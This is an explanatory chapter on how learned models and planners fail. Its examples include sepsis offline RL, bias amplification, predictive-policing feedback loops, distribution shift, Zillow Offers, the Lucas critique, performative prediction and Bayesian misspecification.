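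The model's predictions were also too optimistic about how soon patients would leave intensive care. Of the simulated patients who left and survived, 52.8% were still on vasopressors in their last step, compared with 4.9% in the data. Part of the cause was that the data-preparation code cut off long records after 20 steps and attached the patient's eventual outcome, as if the patient had left at that moment. The model had no information about how long a patient had been in care, so it spread these artificial exits over earlier steps. Komorowski and colleagues had checked the average length of simulated stays, which matched the data closely, but Ji and colleagues compared the full distributions and found far too many short simulated stays.

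A missing variable can make a model's predictions too optimistic. According to his notes, one patient died of respiratory failure with advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. The model had no variable for his tumour, and in all five simulations he survived on modest doses of fluids and vasopressors.

### Sepsis research in 2026

It is still hard to tell whether a learned sepsis policy is better than the doctors, because the answer can depend on how a simulator built from records handles treatments that the records barely cover. In the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, such a treatment has by default the average effect of the better-documented ones. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) reports that under this default, choosing treatments at random scores 0.780 and the doctors score 0.782. If a poorly documented treatment ends the episode instead, the random policy scores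 0.008 and the doctors score 0.416. The paper recommends calling one policy better only when its lowest possible score exceeds the other's highest.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a trade-off behind this problem. A policy that imitates doctors stays close to the evidence but can't improve on their decisions, while one that maximises value tends towards treatments that can't be verified from the records.

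Confounding also remains a problem. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) identifies a "palliative confounder" in records of treatment to support blood pressure. Doctors in palliative care aim for comfort instead of survival, so their decisions are a poor guide for a system that should keep patients alive. The paper reports that this caused a fault in learned policies, which mean squared error, a standard measure of fit, failed to detect. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, but their rule covered only those who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection. It did not cover the man with lung cancer, who moved to comfort care 12 days after his record ended.

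The reward can also be confounded. If it partly reflects how ill patients were at the start, a policy can appear to improve outcomes only because it favours treatments that doctors gave to healthier patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) studied this in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients.

Some studies still judge a policy by whether patients did better when their doctors' choices were closer to its recommendations. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses such regressions, partly because its policies optimize different rewards, so a single value estimate could not compare them fairly. Confounding can still bias the result if doctors agree with the policy more often on easier patients and the regression doesn't fully account for this. Only a trial on new patients would settle this, and a 2026 review, *Hyper-inflammation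 and immunosuppression*, says that such systems still need prospective evaluation before hospitals use them.

### From a 60/40 lean to 100/0

Even a model with accurate probabilities can lead to decisions more lopsided than its data, an effect researchers call bias amplification. Suppose doctors gave drug A to 60% of a group of patients and drug B to the other 40%, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two sets. A calibrated model of the doctors assigns each patient a 60% probability of receiving A. A policy that always copies the most likely choice then gives A to every patient.

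This policy is best if the goal is to match the doctors as often as possible. It matches them 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random in a 60/40 ratio would match them only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The rule for choosing causes the amplification, so better calibration would not remove it.

Information about individual patients can. Suppose a test indicates which drug the doctor chose and is right with probability c, whichever drug that was. When the test points to B, the policy should choose B only if

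0.4c > 0.6(1 − c), or c > 0.6.

With a test that is right 55% of the time, everyone therefore still gets A. With a test that is right 75% of the time, the policy gives A to 55% of patients, which is slightly more balanced than the original data. The lean toward A grows most when the model has the least information about the individual case.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this effect in systems that label photographs. For an activity o and a gender g, they calculated

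b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′),

where c(o, g) is the number of images that show the activity with a person of that gender, and the sum runs over both genders. They took every pair in which this share was above one half in the training data and measured how much it rose in the system's predictions. In the training images of cooking, 67% of the cooks were women. In the predictions, 84% were.

The average increase was 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 points for objects in a second dataset. It was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had a share of at least 70%. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the predictions as a group to keep the gender shares close to those in the training data. This cut the amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

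In 2021 Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky pointed out flaws in the measure. It doesn't account for how common each gender is in the dataset. If 70% of the people shown are men, women appear more often than usual in an activity with 60% men, yet the measure counts that activity as leaning towards men. It also combines two different errors, guessing the activity from the person's gender and guessing the gender from the activity. Their replacement accounts for the overall shares and scores the two errors separately.

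### When patrols produce the data

If every patient gets drug A, the hospital also stops collecting evidence about drug B. A system whose decisions determine its future data can reinforce its own mistakes in this way. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police.

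In the simplest model, one officer covers districts A and B and is the only person who records crime. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, patrols the district it stands for and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of patrols that each receives settles at a random level. Starting from one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including one that sends 95% of patrols to A. If the rates differ, the next ball comes from B with probability

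n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B),

where n is the number of balls and λ the chance of finding a crime on a visit. Past records therefore count on top of the crime rate, because they determine where the officer looks. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share of patrols approaches 100% with certainty, although B has only 52% of the crime.

The theorem gives no timescale, and with such similar rates the process would take practically forever. B's pile grows on average as the 1.1th power of A's. If the piles start out equal, A's has to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, before B's share reaches 90%. The process is much faster when the gap is larger and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day. Over 1,000 days, the first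 district's share of patrols converged on 100%, although a share in proportion to its crime rate would have been 56.7%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If these reports reflect true crime rates and count as much as crimes that patrols discover, the first Oakland district gets about 60% of the patrols by Ensign and colleagues' formula, only 3 percentage points too many. But in their simulations of PredPol, a widely used policing program, the loop seemed to persist even with many reports from residents.

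One correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, the system keeps only 10% of the crimes they find in A, but 90% of those they find in B. The expected numbers of new records are then 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B for B, which are in proportion to the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. With this change, PredPol's simulated predictions fluctuated around the correct split.

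The correction resembles importance sampling and shares its weakness. If patrols rarely visit a district, it provides few observations, however much weight each one gets. The method also assumes that officers are equally likely to find and record a given crime in either district. If they make more arrests for the same behaviour in A, the corrected data will still show more crime there. Patrols may also deter crime and so change the rate that the software is meant to predict.

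### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who applied PredPol's published algorithm to the city's drug-crime records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard had 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as other areas, according to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland*. Lum and Isaac compared the records with estimates, based on a public health survey, of where drug users lived. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although estimated drug use was similar across racial groups.

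This disparity came from the original records, before any feedback. The loop appeared when Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would lead to extra arrests, according to a column from the American Mathematical Society. The algorithm then predicted more and more crime in the same places.

The simulation used no data on race, yet the location of past arrests was enough to produce the disparity. PredPol's defence that its algorithm doesn't use such data therefore doesn't rule out bias. The Markup (2021) raises a stronger objection, that the study didn't use any of the predictions PredPol had given to police.

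Critics could also object that people don't necessarily buy or use drugs where they live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, responds in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It adds that the feedback result doesn't depend on these estimates, because the algorithm will increasingly favour the targeted areas if police find additional crime there.

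How much additional crime police find depends on the offence. They discover many drug crimes themselves, so drug records are especially prone to the feedback loop. Victims report most burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby, so a program that used only those reports would have a much weaker loop, or none.

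## What happens when the world changes after training?

In the policing simulations, the records became less accurate while the crime rates stayed fixed. In practice, the world can change too, and a model that was accurate when its training ended can become wrong even though the model itself stays the same. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, which means that the planner uses the model in conditions that differ from those that produced the training data.

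### Three kinds of change

The chance that a training record shows the robot in state s, taking action a and reaching state s′ is

d(s, a) × P(s′ | s, a),

where d is how often the data contain that state and action. Either factor can change.

Suppose the delivery robot collected its data in a dry summer, and then autumn brings rain. A wet ramp was always slippery, so P is unchanged, but the robot now meets situations that were rare in the data. Suppose instead that the weather stays dry and the ramp's coating wears off. The situations look the same, but the slip rate has risen from 2% to 30%, so P has changed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) defines this kind of change, a dynamics shift, as P_test(· | s, a) ≠ P_train(· | s, a) for some state and action, while the task and the starting states stay the same. The robot's own decisions can also change P. If its wheels wear the coating away, P depends on the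 policy, and the 2% forecast becomes less accurate as the planner relies on it to send the robot over the ramp.

After rain, the dry-weather records are still correct, and the model only needs some wet crossings as well. After the coating has worn off, the old records are misleading, and each of them slows the correction. Say the model averages over all past crossings, and it starts with 1,000 crossings and 20 slips. After n more crossings at the new rate, its estimate is

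(20 + 0.3n) / (1,000 + n),

which doesn't reach the 20% threshold until n = 1,800. At an average loss of 5 minutes per crossing, the delay costs 150 hours.

A model that averages only the latest 50 crossings would reach the threshold after about 32. But averaging so few crossings makes the estimate noisy. On a ramp with a true slip rate of 15%, an average over 50 crossings comes out above 20% about 12% of the time. The robot then switches to the corridor, gets no new data about the ramp, and may never go back. The robot can miss improvements for the same reason. If the staff put a new coating on a ramp that the robot avoids, it can take 9 minutes longer than necessary on every trip even though all its predictions about the corridor are correct.

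Whether a change counts as a new situation or a new rule depends on what the state includes. If the robot could measure the coating's thickness, a worn ramp would be another situation under the same rules, and a model trained on coatings of every thickness could handle it.

### How planners leave their own data

Even if the weather stays the same, a planner can create new situations by acting differently from the people who collected the data. Suppose the staff drove the robot over the ramp slowly on 99 crossings out of 100. The model predicts a 2% slip rate at any speed. That is right for slow crossings, but the true rate at double speed is 60%.

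On crossings like the staff's, the model's average error is only 0.58 percentage points, because just one crossing in 100 is fast. But the planner compares speeds and chooses the fast one every time, because a fast crossing takes 5 minutes without a slip and the model predicts an average of 6.1 minutes. Fast crossings actually take 38 minutes on average, and the model's error on them is 58 percentage points.

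In general, if e(s, a) is the model's error and d_π is how often policy π visits each state and action, then

Σ d_π(s, a) e(s, a) ≤ C × Σ d(s, a) e(s, a),

where C is the largest ratio of d_π to d. In the example C is 100. If the planner chooses something that the data never contain, C is infinite, and accuracy on the data guarantees nothing.

A planner that copied the staff exactly would have C = 1, but it would be no faster than them. To improve on them, it has to do something they did less often. Adding fast crossings to the data would correct this error, but the planner would then choose whatever looked best in the corrected model, which could be another gap in the data. Zidan and colleagues describe disagreement among several models trained on the same task as a common warning sign of such gaps, but its reliability is a separate question.

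### Changing the dynamics under a trained model

Several studies from late 2026 change the physics of a simulated world after training, then try to restore the planner's performance. They use compact latent models called JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures).

*JEPA-TTT* considers a single change that lasts for the whole test. The system keeps training its model during use, a method called test-time training, by comparing each prediction with what the camera then shows. It doesn't receive its score while it adapts, so it can't learn directly which plans succeed.

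*LeMémoire* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed. It stores the outcomes of the robot's recent actions, infers a code for the hidden dynamics from them, and uses that code to make predictions. This resembles adding the coating's thickness to the state, except that the system infers the thickness from how the robot moves. The paper tests planning under 82 conditions in three standard environments. These include changes within the training range, changes outside it, changes to properties that never varied in training, and combinations of changes. *LeMémoire* did better than test-time training of the same underlying model when the dynamics were out of range or several properties changed together. Estimating a short code may need fewer observations than adjusting a whole network, but it relies on training that covered a variety of worlds.

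Both papers aim to improve planning. A planner also needs to know whether the model's confidence falls when its predictions start to fail, and progress on that has been slower. According to *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), existing methods for adapting these models during use offer no calibration. Without calibration, the planner may get no sign that predictions have become less reliable after the world changes.

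*How Uncertain Is My Action?* keeps the model frozen and estimates what distortion of the robot's commands would explain its observations, with error bars and a limit on false alarms. For example, a worn motor might move an arm about 8 cm for every 10 cm commanded, with random variation of 1 cm. One movement gives an estimate of the motor's strength with a standard error of 0.1. After 16 movements the standard error falls to 0.025, so an estimate of 0.80 is clearly below full strength, which is 1. The error bars are this narrow because the method assumes a particular form of change. If the floor has become slippery in one corner, no single motor strength describes what happened, and the estimate could be wrong despite its narrow error bars.

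### The Minab strike

A system can also act on a single outdated fact, as may have happened when a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The details below come from CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting. US intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and analysts recorded the new use in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, to flag outdated entries. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Stewart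 and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), so Maven's part in the strike remains unsettled. If the press account is right, the error was in the state s, the description of the present situation, and not in a learned rule about what follows from an action. Someone with a recent photograph can correct a target record because it states one fact about one place, whereas a learned model has no single entry to correct because it blends old observations into many predictions.

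### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers is the best-documented commercial failure of this kind. Zillow runs US property websites, and in 2018 it began buying homes for cash, renovating them and reselling them. Its world model was a set of price forecasts. According to the shareholder complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), Zillow began with an estimate of a home's current value, which a pricing expert adjusted. Computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time, and Zillow based its offer on the result. From February 2021, it made initial offers in some markets without the pricing expert.

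On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said the business had needed to forecast house prices three to six months ahead, accurately enough to keep its profit or loss per home within 2 percentage points of breakeven. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the aim had been to earn money as a market maker without betting on house prices.

In the first half of 2021, home prices rose faster than the forecasts. Zillow made a 5.76% profit per home in the second quarter and decided to buy homes faster. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and the company expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter. Both figures were well outside the 2-point range, in opposite directions.

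By then Zillow owned far more homes. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Its inventory grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September (Zillow, *Reported Consolidated Results*). In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the inventory by $304 million, about 7.5% of its cost, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast a further $240 million to $265 million of losses, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy. It also announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

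Barton told investors that Zillow could have blamed exceptional events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to assume such surprises wouldn't happen again. The business would also have needed to be many times larger to make steady profits, and at that size the same forecasting errors could have endangered the whole company.

The November estimates were also inaccurate. Three months later, Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. This supports its claim that prices were hard to forecast, and suggests that the write-down somewhat overstated how much it had overpaid.

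### Drift or selection?

Zillow's explanation is drift, a change in the relation between a home's features and its price six months later. But sellers also chose which offers to accept, and they would tend to accept the ones that were too high. This selection can cause losses even in a stable market.

Suppose a company's valuations are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. It offers 6.4% less than its valuation, to cover costs and profit. If every seller knows what their home is worth and accepts any offer above that, 10% of them accept, which is about the acceptance rate Zillow reported among serious sellers. The company has overvalued these homes by 8.8% on average, so it pays 2.4% too much for them. The winning plan is overestimated in the same way when a planner compares plans, except that here the sellers choose.

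Real sellers know less than this, and some will take a lower price for a quick sale, but they do know about damp walls or a noisy neighbour. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) found that a simple formula based on recorded features explained the prices that such companies paid, and that the companies favoured markets where automated valuations had small errors. Buchak and colleagues infer that quick offers miss features that are hard to capture in an algorithm, which exposes the buyer to selection. The business-school case *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) lists selection as one possible reason for the programme's failure.

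Drift can explain the swing from a profit of nearly 6% to a loss of 5% to 7%. Selection alone can't easily explain it, because selection would have operated in the spring as well, but it makes the damage from drift larger. In the example, if a slowing market makes every valuation 3% too high, the share of sellers who accept rises from 10% to 25%. If every valuation is 3% too low, the share falls to 3%. The company therefore buys about eight times as many homes when its valuations are 3% too high as when they are 3% too low. Buying thousands of homes doesn't average out the error, because they are all in the same market.

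The shareholders who sued Zillow offered another explanation. They said Zillow was missing its purchase targets in early 2021 and concluded that its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It started "Project Ketchup", in which managers raised offers an average of 4% to 8% above the algorithm's price between about June and August. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, according to the complaint as summarised in the same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). Zillow also cut contractors' pay, many contractors then turned down work, and unrenovated homes piled up. Bloomberg's *Zillow’s zeal to outbid for homes backfires in flipping fumble* reported in 2021 that Zillow had changed its algorithms to make higher offers and won more homes than it could process.

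*Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October that the company had agreed to settle, subject to court approval, so no trial has tested these allegations. If they are true, the extra 4% to 8% was about as large as the entire expected loss per home, and the algorithm's own prices may have been roughly sound. But the two explanations are compatible. The managers raised offers to correct a forecast that had been too low in the spring, and the higher offers were in effect just as price growth slowed. In that case, the mistake was assuming that the spring's forecasting error would continue, whether a person or an algorithm made that assumption.

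Kahn (2021), in *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 of the homes. Zillow overpaid much more in some cities than in others, which a national slowdown alone would not explain.

### The Lucas critique

House prices changed mostly for reasons outside Zillow's control. In other cases, people change their behaviour because the planner changes its policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that this made the large economic models of the time unsuitable for comparing policies, however well they forecast the next few quarters.

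Those models had the form

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t),

where y is the state of the economy, x includes the government's choices, θ is a set of estimated parameters and ε is random shocks. To test a policy, economists changed x and kept θ fixed. But θ summarises how people decide to spend, invest and set wages, and those decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes their expectations, and so changes θ.

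Lucas's first example is household spending. On a theory due to Milton Friedman, people spend a share k of their long-run income and largely ignore temporary gains and losses. An economist who compares spending with current income will therefore measure a response of

k × Var(long-run income) / [Var(long-run income) + Var(temporary income)].

Suppose people spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of long-run income (k = 0.9), and changes in long-run income account for a third of the variation in income. The economist finds that people spend 30 cents of each extra dollar. This predicts spending well as long as incomes vary as they did before. Now the government plans a permanent tax cut of $100 per household. The model predicts $30 of extra spending, but people recognise that the gain is permanent and spend $90. Their preferences haven't changed, but the model was fitted to income changes that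 were mostly temporary.

Recording how ill each patient was would have corrected the hospital model, because the treatment's effect on a given patient didn't depend on the planner's rule. Here, the effect of an extra dollar does depend on the rule behind it. Economists responded by trying to model preferences and technology directly, since a change of policy shouldn't change either.

Lucas accepted that forecasts could be good and would probably improve. Forecasters already re-estimated their equations often and corrected them for recent errors. He compared this with a model in which the parameters follow a random walk, θ_{t+1} = θ_t + ξ_t, where ξ is a random step. Recent data then give a good forecast for the next period, but the uncertainty about θ grows without limit with every step ahead. Zillow made a similar adjustment in June 2021, when it announced that its valuation algorithm would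 react more quickly to market trends. That can improve an estimate of today's price but add little to a forecast of the price six months later.

The critique doesn't show that every policy change will ruin a model. Lucas noted that people usually adapt slowly, and Keynesian economists disputed that such changes in behaviour explained the high unemployment and inflation of the 1970s. How much θ moves has to be judged from evidence in each case.

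### Predictions that change what they predict

The obvious response to all these changes is to retrain the model. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied when that works in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is about. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes z that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on one outcome. The performative risk is

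PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A setting θ_S is a stable point if it is the best fit to the data that it produces itself:

θ_S = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S).

Retraining at a stable point leaves θ unchanged. The optimum, by contrast, is the θ with the lowest PR(θ), which accounts for how the data would change with θ.

Suppose a fleet of robots shares the ramp, and their wheels leave dust that cleaners remove every night. If a share u of the day's trips uses the ramp, the slip rate is 5% + 30% × u. The planner sends half the trips over the ramp when the forecast slip rate is 20%. For each percentage point the forecast is below 20%, it sends an additional 2% of the day's trips over the ramp, and for each point above, it sends 2% fewer. Every night, the model sets its forecast for the next day to that day's slip rate.

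If the first forecast is 5%, 80% of the trips use the ramp and the slip rate is 29%. That rate becomes the next day's forecast, so only 32% of the trips use the ramp and the rate falls to 14.6%. The next two rates are 23.2% and 18.1%, and the forecast eventually settles at 20%. A planner that moved 5% of the trips for each percentage point change in the forecast would instead send every robot over the ramp one day and none the next. The slip rate would alternate between 35% and 5%, and every forecast would be wrong by 30 points.

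*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general condition. Let ε be the most that D(θ) can shift when θ changes by one unit, m the minimum curvature of the loss, and β a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. If

ε < m/β,

repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point. For squared error m and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. In the example it is 0.6 for the first planner and up to 1.5 for the second. If any of the assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and a planner that switches all its traffic at a threshold fails the condition on ε outright.

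At the stable point the forecast of 20% is exactly right, but the fleet gains nothing from having a ramp:

| Share of trips over the ramp | Slip rate | Average time over all trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20.0 min |
| 25% | 12.5% | 19.1 min |
| 50% (stable point) | 20% | 20.0 min |
| 100% | 35% | 27.5 min |

The best plan sends only a quarter of the trips over the ramp. Retraining doesn't lead the planner to this plan, because the slip rate depends on how many robots the planner sends over the ramp and the model ignores that effect. A model that predicted the slip rate for each level of traffic would let the planner compare the rows of the table.

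In this example the forecasts are good and the travel times suffer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the stable point can also be the worst possible choice by the model's own loss. A one-variable case shows how. Let the loss be ½θ² − θz, and suppose that using θ produces the outcome z = 0.75θ. For any fixed z the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ shrinks towards zero. But the performative risk is

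½θ² − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at zero. Each round lowers the loss on the latest data and raises the loss that the model will actually incur. In this family of cases, it happens whenever ε lies between half of m/β and m/β itself, where retraining reliably converges.

When decisions have only a weak effect on outcomes, the stable point is close to the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/m, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the outcome. Weather forecasts have almost no effect on the weather, so ε is practically zero and retraining on recent weather is safe in this respect. Retraining may not be safe for a planner that directs most of the traffic in a building or sets most of the prices in a market.

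## Can more data make a wrong model more confident?

Even if the world never changes, retraining also fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters θ matches the real process. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the effect of a poor initial guess about θ, but generally not the effect of misspecification. The model's error bars narrow as data accumulate, but they can narrow around a wrong answer.

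### Where belief ends up

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over the values of θ, and each observation shifts probability towards the values that predicted it well. The result is the posterior. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked where this process leads if every available value is wrong. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of values. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much more flexible models. The set consists of the values closest to the truth in relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

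D(P ‖ Q_θ) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q_θ(y) ],

where P is the true distribution of outcomes y and Q_θ is the model's. In words: for each outcome, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is in reality than in the model, then average over the outcomes that really occur. The result is zero only if the two distributions match.

"Closest" can still be very far away. After n independent observations, the log of the odds in favour of θ over a rival θ′ has changed by about

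n × [ D(P ‖ Q_θ′) − D(P ‖ Q_θ) ].

Only the difference between the two distances matters, so if both values are badly wrong but one is slightly less wrong, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with n.

Berk also showed that the set can contain several values and that belief need not settle on any of them. The economists Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of someone who tosses a fair coin but thinks it must land heads either 25% or 75% of the time. The two values are equally far from the truth. If heads is ahead by h tosses, the odds in favour of 75% are 3^h to 1. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 is typical, which gives odds of more than 10⁴⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the two wrong values. When the lead switches sides, the person becomes nearly certain of the other value.

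### The ramp in the rain

Suppose the delivery robot slips on 5% of dry crossings and 55% of wet ones, and 90% of its crossings are dry. Its model has a single slip rate and no place for weather. The closest such rate is the overall average,

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%.

After 10,000 crossings, the model's estimate is 10%, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and the data favour 10% over 12% by about 450 million to one. But on wet days the model predicts an average of 15 minutes for the ramp, when the true average is 37.5. So the robot takes the ramp and loses an average of 17.5 minutes compared with the corridor. A million crossings would shrink the margin of error to 0.03 points but would not correct the wet-day prediction.

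The model is calibrated over all days, since the ramp averages 15 minutes, as predicted, compared with 20 for the corridor. A planner that took the corridor only on wet days would average 13.25 minutes. Ignoring the weather therefore adds just 1.75 minutes on average, but the whole delay falls on wet days, and the average rises in a rainy season. If 40% of days were wet, the ramp would average 22.5 minutes, and the robot would do better to take the corridor every day than the ramp every day.

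The error bar can be too narrow even for the overall average. Suppose the 10,000 crossings took place over 100 days, with 100 crossings a day, and each day was either wet or dry throughout. The average then depends heavily on how many of those days were wet. Its real standard error is 1.5 points, but the model reports a fifth of that because it treats every crossing as independent. The model's 95% interval would contain the true long-run rate only about 30% of the time. Jewson describes the general problem, which is that Bayesian intervals from a misspecified model no longer reliably indicate how often they contain the value being estimated.

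A common repair raises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data, to a power w below 1. Statisticians call w the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w.

Each observation then counts for less. In this example, w = 0.04 would give roughly the right error bar, as if the robot had made about 400 crossings. Jewson reviews several ways to set w, including choosing it so that the intervals have the right coverage in repeated samples. But a single w can't in general correct the intervals for every parameter. In this example it also leaves the estimate at 10%, so the robot still takes the ramp in the rain.

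A simple check of the model against the data would expose the fault. If the slip rate were always 10%, a day with 55 slips in 100 crossings would practically never happen, yet the record contains about ten such days. Bayes' rule only compares settings of the same model with each other, so somebody has to do this check separately and then add weather to the state.

### When Bayesian learning misses the best available model

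In Berk's result, the learner at least ends up with the closest available model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed by simulation that this can fail in an ordinary curve-fitting problem, because the theorems that guarantee it depend on conditions that a wrong model may not meet.

Grünwald and van Ommen generated each data point with a coin toss. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, both x and y were exactly zero. The best prediction is therefore the flat line y = 0. The Bayesian learner could choose among polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed equally strong noise at every x. These included the flat line, which had a substantial prior probability. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved towards more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly.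 The points at exactly zero caused the failure, even though they lay on the flat line. The same method worked well without them.

The cause was the assumption about noise, which prevents any single polynomial in the set from giving predictions that are certain at x = 0 and uncertain elsewhere. A blend of many wiggly curves can give such predictions if the curves all pass close to zero at x = 0 and differ everywhere else. Bayes' rule favours the blend over the flat line because the blend gives the data a higher probability, even though its average curve predicts y less well.

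Their remedy, SafeBayes, uses the data to choose a lower learning rate. For each candidate rate, it goes through the data in order and tests how well individual curves drawn from the posterior predict the next point. It tests the curves individually because their average can predict well even when they don't. With 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right. Choosing the rate by Bayes' rule didn't lower it enough.

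A lower rate improves the predictions here because it gives more weight to the prior, which favoured simple curves. On the ramp, no setting of the model includes the weather, so there is no better setting for the prior to favour. Grünwald and van Ommen show that such failures can happen in principle, but caution that further study is needed to find out whether they occur in real data.

### Beliefs that produce their own evidence

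In these examples, the data arrive whatever the learner thinks. A planner, like the patrol software, helps to determine the data it learns from next. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, described the points at which such a loop can come to rest, and their 2015 paper extended the idea to Markov decision processes. In the simplest case, a policy π and a parameter value θ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if

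- π is the best policy when the transition probabilities are P̂_θ, and
- θ minimises Σ d_π(s, a) × D(P(· | s, a) ‖ P̂_θ(· | s, a)),

where d_π(s, a) is how often the policy visits each state and action in the long run. In other words, the policy is optimal according to the model, and the model is the best fit to the data that the policy produces. Neither condition requires the policy to work well in reality.

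In one example, a worker looking for a job knows what wages employers pay but has to learn how often offers come. The worker assumes that the chance of an offer is always the same, when in fact dismissals are most common when offers are scarce.

Suppose each month is equally likely to be strong or weak for the economy. Someone without a job gets an offer in 80% of strong months and 20% of weak ones, or 50% on average. Employers dismiss 20% of their staff in weak months and nobody in strong ones. The worker can observe the offer rate only while unemployed. If the month began with a dismissal, the economy is weak and the chance of an offer is 20%. In other months without work, it averages 50%. The worker's estimate mixes the two, so it falls below the true average of 50%. This leads the worker to accept lower wages and so spend fewer months searching in ordinary conditions. Months that began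 with a dismissal then make up more of the evidence, which keeps the estimate low.

If wages are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the monthly discount factor is 0.95, Esponda and Pouzo's equations give an equilibrium in which the worker puts the chance of an offer at 43% and accepts any wage above 0.42. A worker with the right model would accept only wages above 0.46. The worker with the wrong model has no reason to suspect an error, because offers come in 43% of the months the worker can observe.

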